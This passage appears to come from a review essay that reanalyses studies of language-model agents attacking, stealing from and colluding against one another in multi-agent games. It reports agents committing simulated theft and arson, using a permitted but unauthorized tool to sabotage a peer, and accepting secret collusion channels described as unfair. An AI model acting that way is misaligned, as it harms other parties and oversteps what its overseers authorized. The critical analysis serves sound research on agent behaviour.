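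The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations reported for sharing also fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five with one prompt and in one with the other. Fisher's exact test gives $p\approx0.08$ for that difference, so even the largest contrast in the table could be chance. The results also offer little support for the conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

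### Attack counts depend on who is still alive

The two-agent test had only one level of scarcity. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied the pressure on 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a world called the Survival Arena. Each agent consumes food every turn and dies when its food runs out. Attacking another agent on the same square injures it and costs the attacker 1 token, a currency separate from food.

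| Upkeep | Attacks | All actions | Attacks as a share of actions | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 648 | 11.7% | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 537 | 11.7% | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 419 | 14.6% | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 308 | 12.7% | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 201 | 9.5% | 20 |

The share of actions that were attacks stayed between 9.5% and 14.6% as upkeep rose, with no clear trend. Total attacks fell by three quarters, which seems to be the reverse of what happened in Gathering, but agents at high upkeep also died sooner and took fewer actions of any kind.

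Upkeep also differs from scarcity in Gathering because it changes how much food agents need, not the supply. Eight food sites each produced 3 units per turn, enough to feed twelve agents at an upkeep of 2 but only three at an upkeep of 7. Yet only three or four agents survived to the end in the two runs at an upkeep of 2. Fighting may have killed some agents that the food could have supported, or the agents may have gathered badly. Pasichnyk doesn't report whether frequent attackers lived longer.

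Most settings had only one run, and the results vary a lot. Across earlier versions of the arena, runs with an upkeep of 2 and the same number of food sites produced anywhere from 10 to 85 attacks. This variation also weakens Pasichnyk's finding that competition for mates eliminates aggression. That finding comes from a single run without attacks, which used a smaller map and added actions for communicating and reproducing.

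Crime totals can be misleading when simulations last for different lengths of time. In a simulated society built by the lab Emergence, agents had tools for theft and arson, though IFLScience notes that they could also earn energy harmlessly by socialising and exploring. Fortune (2026) reports 683 crimes over 15 days in the world run by Gemini 3 Flash. Gizmodo reports 183 for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose society collapsed in four days, according to IFLScience. Both worlds therefore averaged about 46 crimes per day.

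GPT-5-mini's world had only two recorded crimes, but all ten of its agents died within a week because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's world remained orderly, and all of its agents survived. Outcomes differed greatly between models facing the same options, but these results don't show whether crime benefited the agents that committed it.

### Attacks that capture resources

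A successful attack clearly brings a gain in the game that Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, gave to 20 agents running GPT-5-mini. Each agent owns military units and productive units, and all of them draw on a shared natural stock. If the stock runs out, everybody loses. An attacker with $r_i$ military units beats a neighbour with $r_j$ if $r_i>r_j$. Both then lose $r_j$ military units, and the attacker captures up to

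$$\min(r_i-r_j,\;p_j)$$

productive units, where $p_j$ is the number the neighbour has.

An agent with 8 military units that attacks a neighbour with 5 military and 15 productive units loses 5 units and captures 3. If the neighbour has only 1 military unit, the agent loses 1 and captures 7. Agents therefore gain most by attacking poorly defended neighbours.

Bhandary and colleagues found that total attacks nearly tripled when agents could see their neighbours' holdings. Agents may have used this information to choose weak targets, but they also had more turns in which to attack. Games with visible holdings lasted longer, whereas most games without them ended early in near-universal extinction. Attacks per turn must therefore have risen by less than the total.

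In some games, agents could also announce whom they planned to attack next. Attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the survival rate fell from 65% to 35%. Yet the shared stock ran out in only 7% of these games, compared with 40% without announcements, possibly because fewer agents were drawing on it, as with time-outs in the commons game.

Agents attacked less when they learned how little of a scarce stock remained. Total attacks fell from 284 to 223, with five runs in each condition, and every run still ended in extinction. This differs from Gathering, where agents attacked more when apples were scarce. However, the experimenters had told agents that they could restore the stock when they couldn't, so the agents may have turned from attacking to trying to restore it.

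Victims can respond to theft too. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents remember recent events and die when they run out of energy. Repeated thefts led to an escalating exchange between two agents. One then moved away to avoid conflict, while the other kept watching for further attacks.

### Combat code that couldn't help

A language model can also write an agent's whole policy in advance. Gallego asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to each write a program for Gathering, tested each program with ten agents and had the model revise it three times. One version of the experiment gave the models only the average reward per agent, while the other added the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with short definitions.

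With the extra measures, the models wrote programs that divided the map by walking distance, so that each square belonged to the nearest agent. Agents collected the apples in their own area, waited there for more to grow, and never fired.

With reward alone, a typical program gave each agent a fixed vertical strip of the map and added a combat routine. An agent always fired if the shot would remove an opponent straight ahead from play. Otherwise, it turned to line up such a shot, chased wounded opponents within eight squares, or fired at healthy ones that came very close. It fled if one more hit would remove it from play.

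The models wrote combat routines even though combat couldn't raise the score, which was averaged over all ten agents, each running the same program. The steps spent on aiming and chasing could only lower it.

The prompt may have encouraged them. It described the model as a game-theory expert designing for a social dilemma, explained the beam, and supplied ready-made functions for targeting opponents, including one called "exploitative_action". Defining peace as the absence of aggressive beaming may also have suggested that firing was undesirable, although the prompt's only stated goal was the highest reward.

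Gallego says combat wasted actions, but the fighting made little difference to scores. Claude's programs collected 3.53 apples per step with the extra measures and 3.47 without them, and Gemini's collected 4.59 and 4.58. About 120 apples that each take 25 steps to return can supply at most 4.8 per step, so Gemini's programs were close to the limit in both cases.

To find out whether attacking benefits a single agent, researchers would have to let that agent run a different program from the others and score it separately. Judging by the fixed-supply model, it would gain little even then. With ten agents and a 25-step time-out, the attacker's share of the harvest a removed rival would have collected amounts to less than three steps of its own harvest, and removing a rival takes at least two hits.

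### Rivalry and alliances among newer models

Agents can also choose harmful actions that lower their own score. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language-model agents competed for points called karma and could see one another's positions. The two that made harmful picks most often finished last, and the three that made them least often finished first. To estimate how harmful picks affected each agent's score, the paper replaced the result of each one with the agent's own average result from picks in the safest category. With this change, nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma.

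The harm in this game doesn't fall on co-players, and the calculation assumes extra safe picks would have done as well as the earlier ones. But the same comparison would be useful in a game with a time-out beam, where researchers could estimate what an agent would have collected if it had never fired it.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tests current models in a setting where harming a peer does increase an agent's reward. Agents work on separate tasks, and their reward falls when the peer succeeds, as in the competitive objective $U_i$ described earlier. They have a tool that can disrupt a peer's work. The system permits them to use it this way, but they aren't authorized to do so.

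Agents acted against a peer when three conditions held at once: their reward was relative, they could see they were losing, and a single available action would turn the peer's lead into their own. None of the three was enough alone. In one setting, 43 of the 44 violations came from an agent that at that moment couldn't get into a slot it needed. These results agree with the predictions for agents that care about relative payoff, except that whether agents used the harmful action depended on how the setting represented it. The payoffs alone would favour the action under any description.

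Agents may also attack as a team. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) adapted Clean Up for four language-model agents that can freeze an adjacent player for five steps. They offered agents a secret channel to a partner or secret strategic hints, and described both as unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused under this description, but often accepted when a neutral description left out the unfairness.

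An alliance reduces the benefit to bystanders. If apples are scarce and one of four agents is frozen, the other three share what it would have picked. A lone attacker gets a third of this, while two allies together get two thirds. In games of 30 steps, the victim also loses a sixth of its playing time to a single freeze.

Once alliances formed, their members coordinated against the other players, and a lasting gap in scores opened. Zeng and Rudzicz ran these games with only four small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tools also let partners share information about the game, so the gap doesn't show how much they gained from freezing their rivals.
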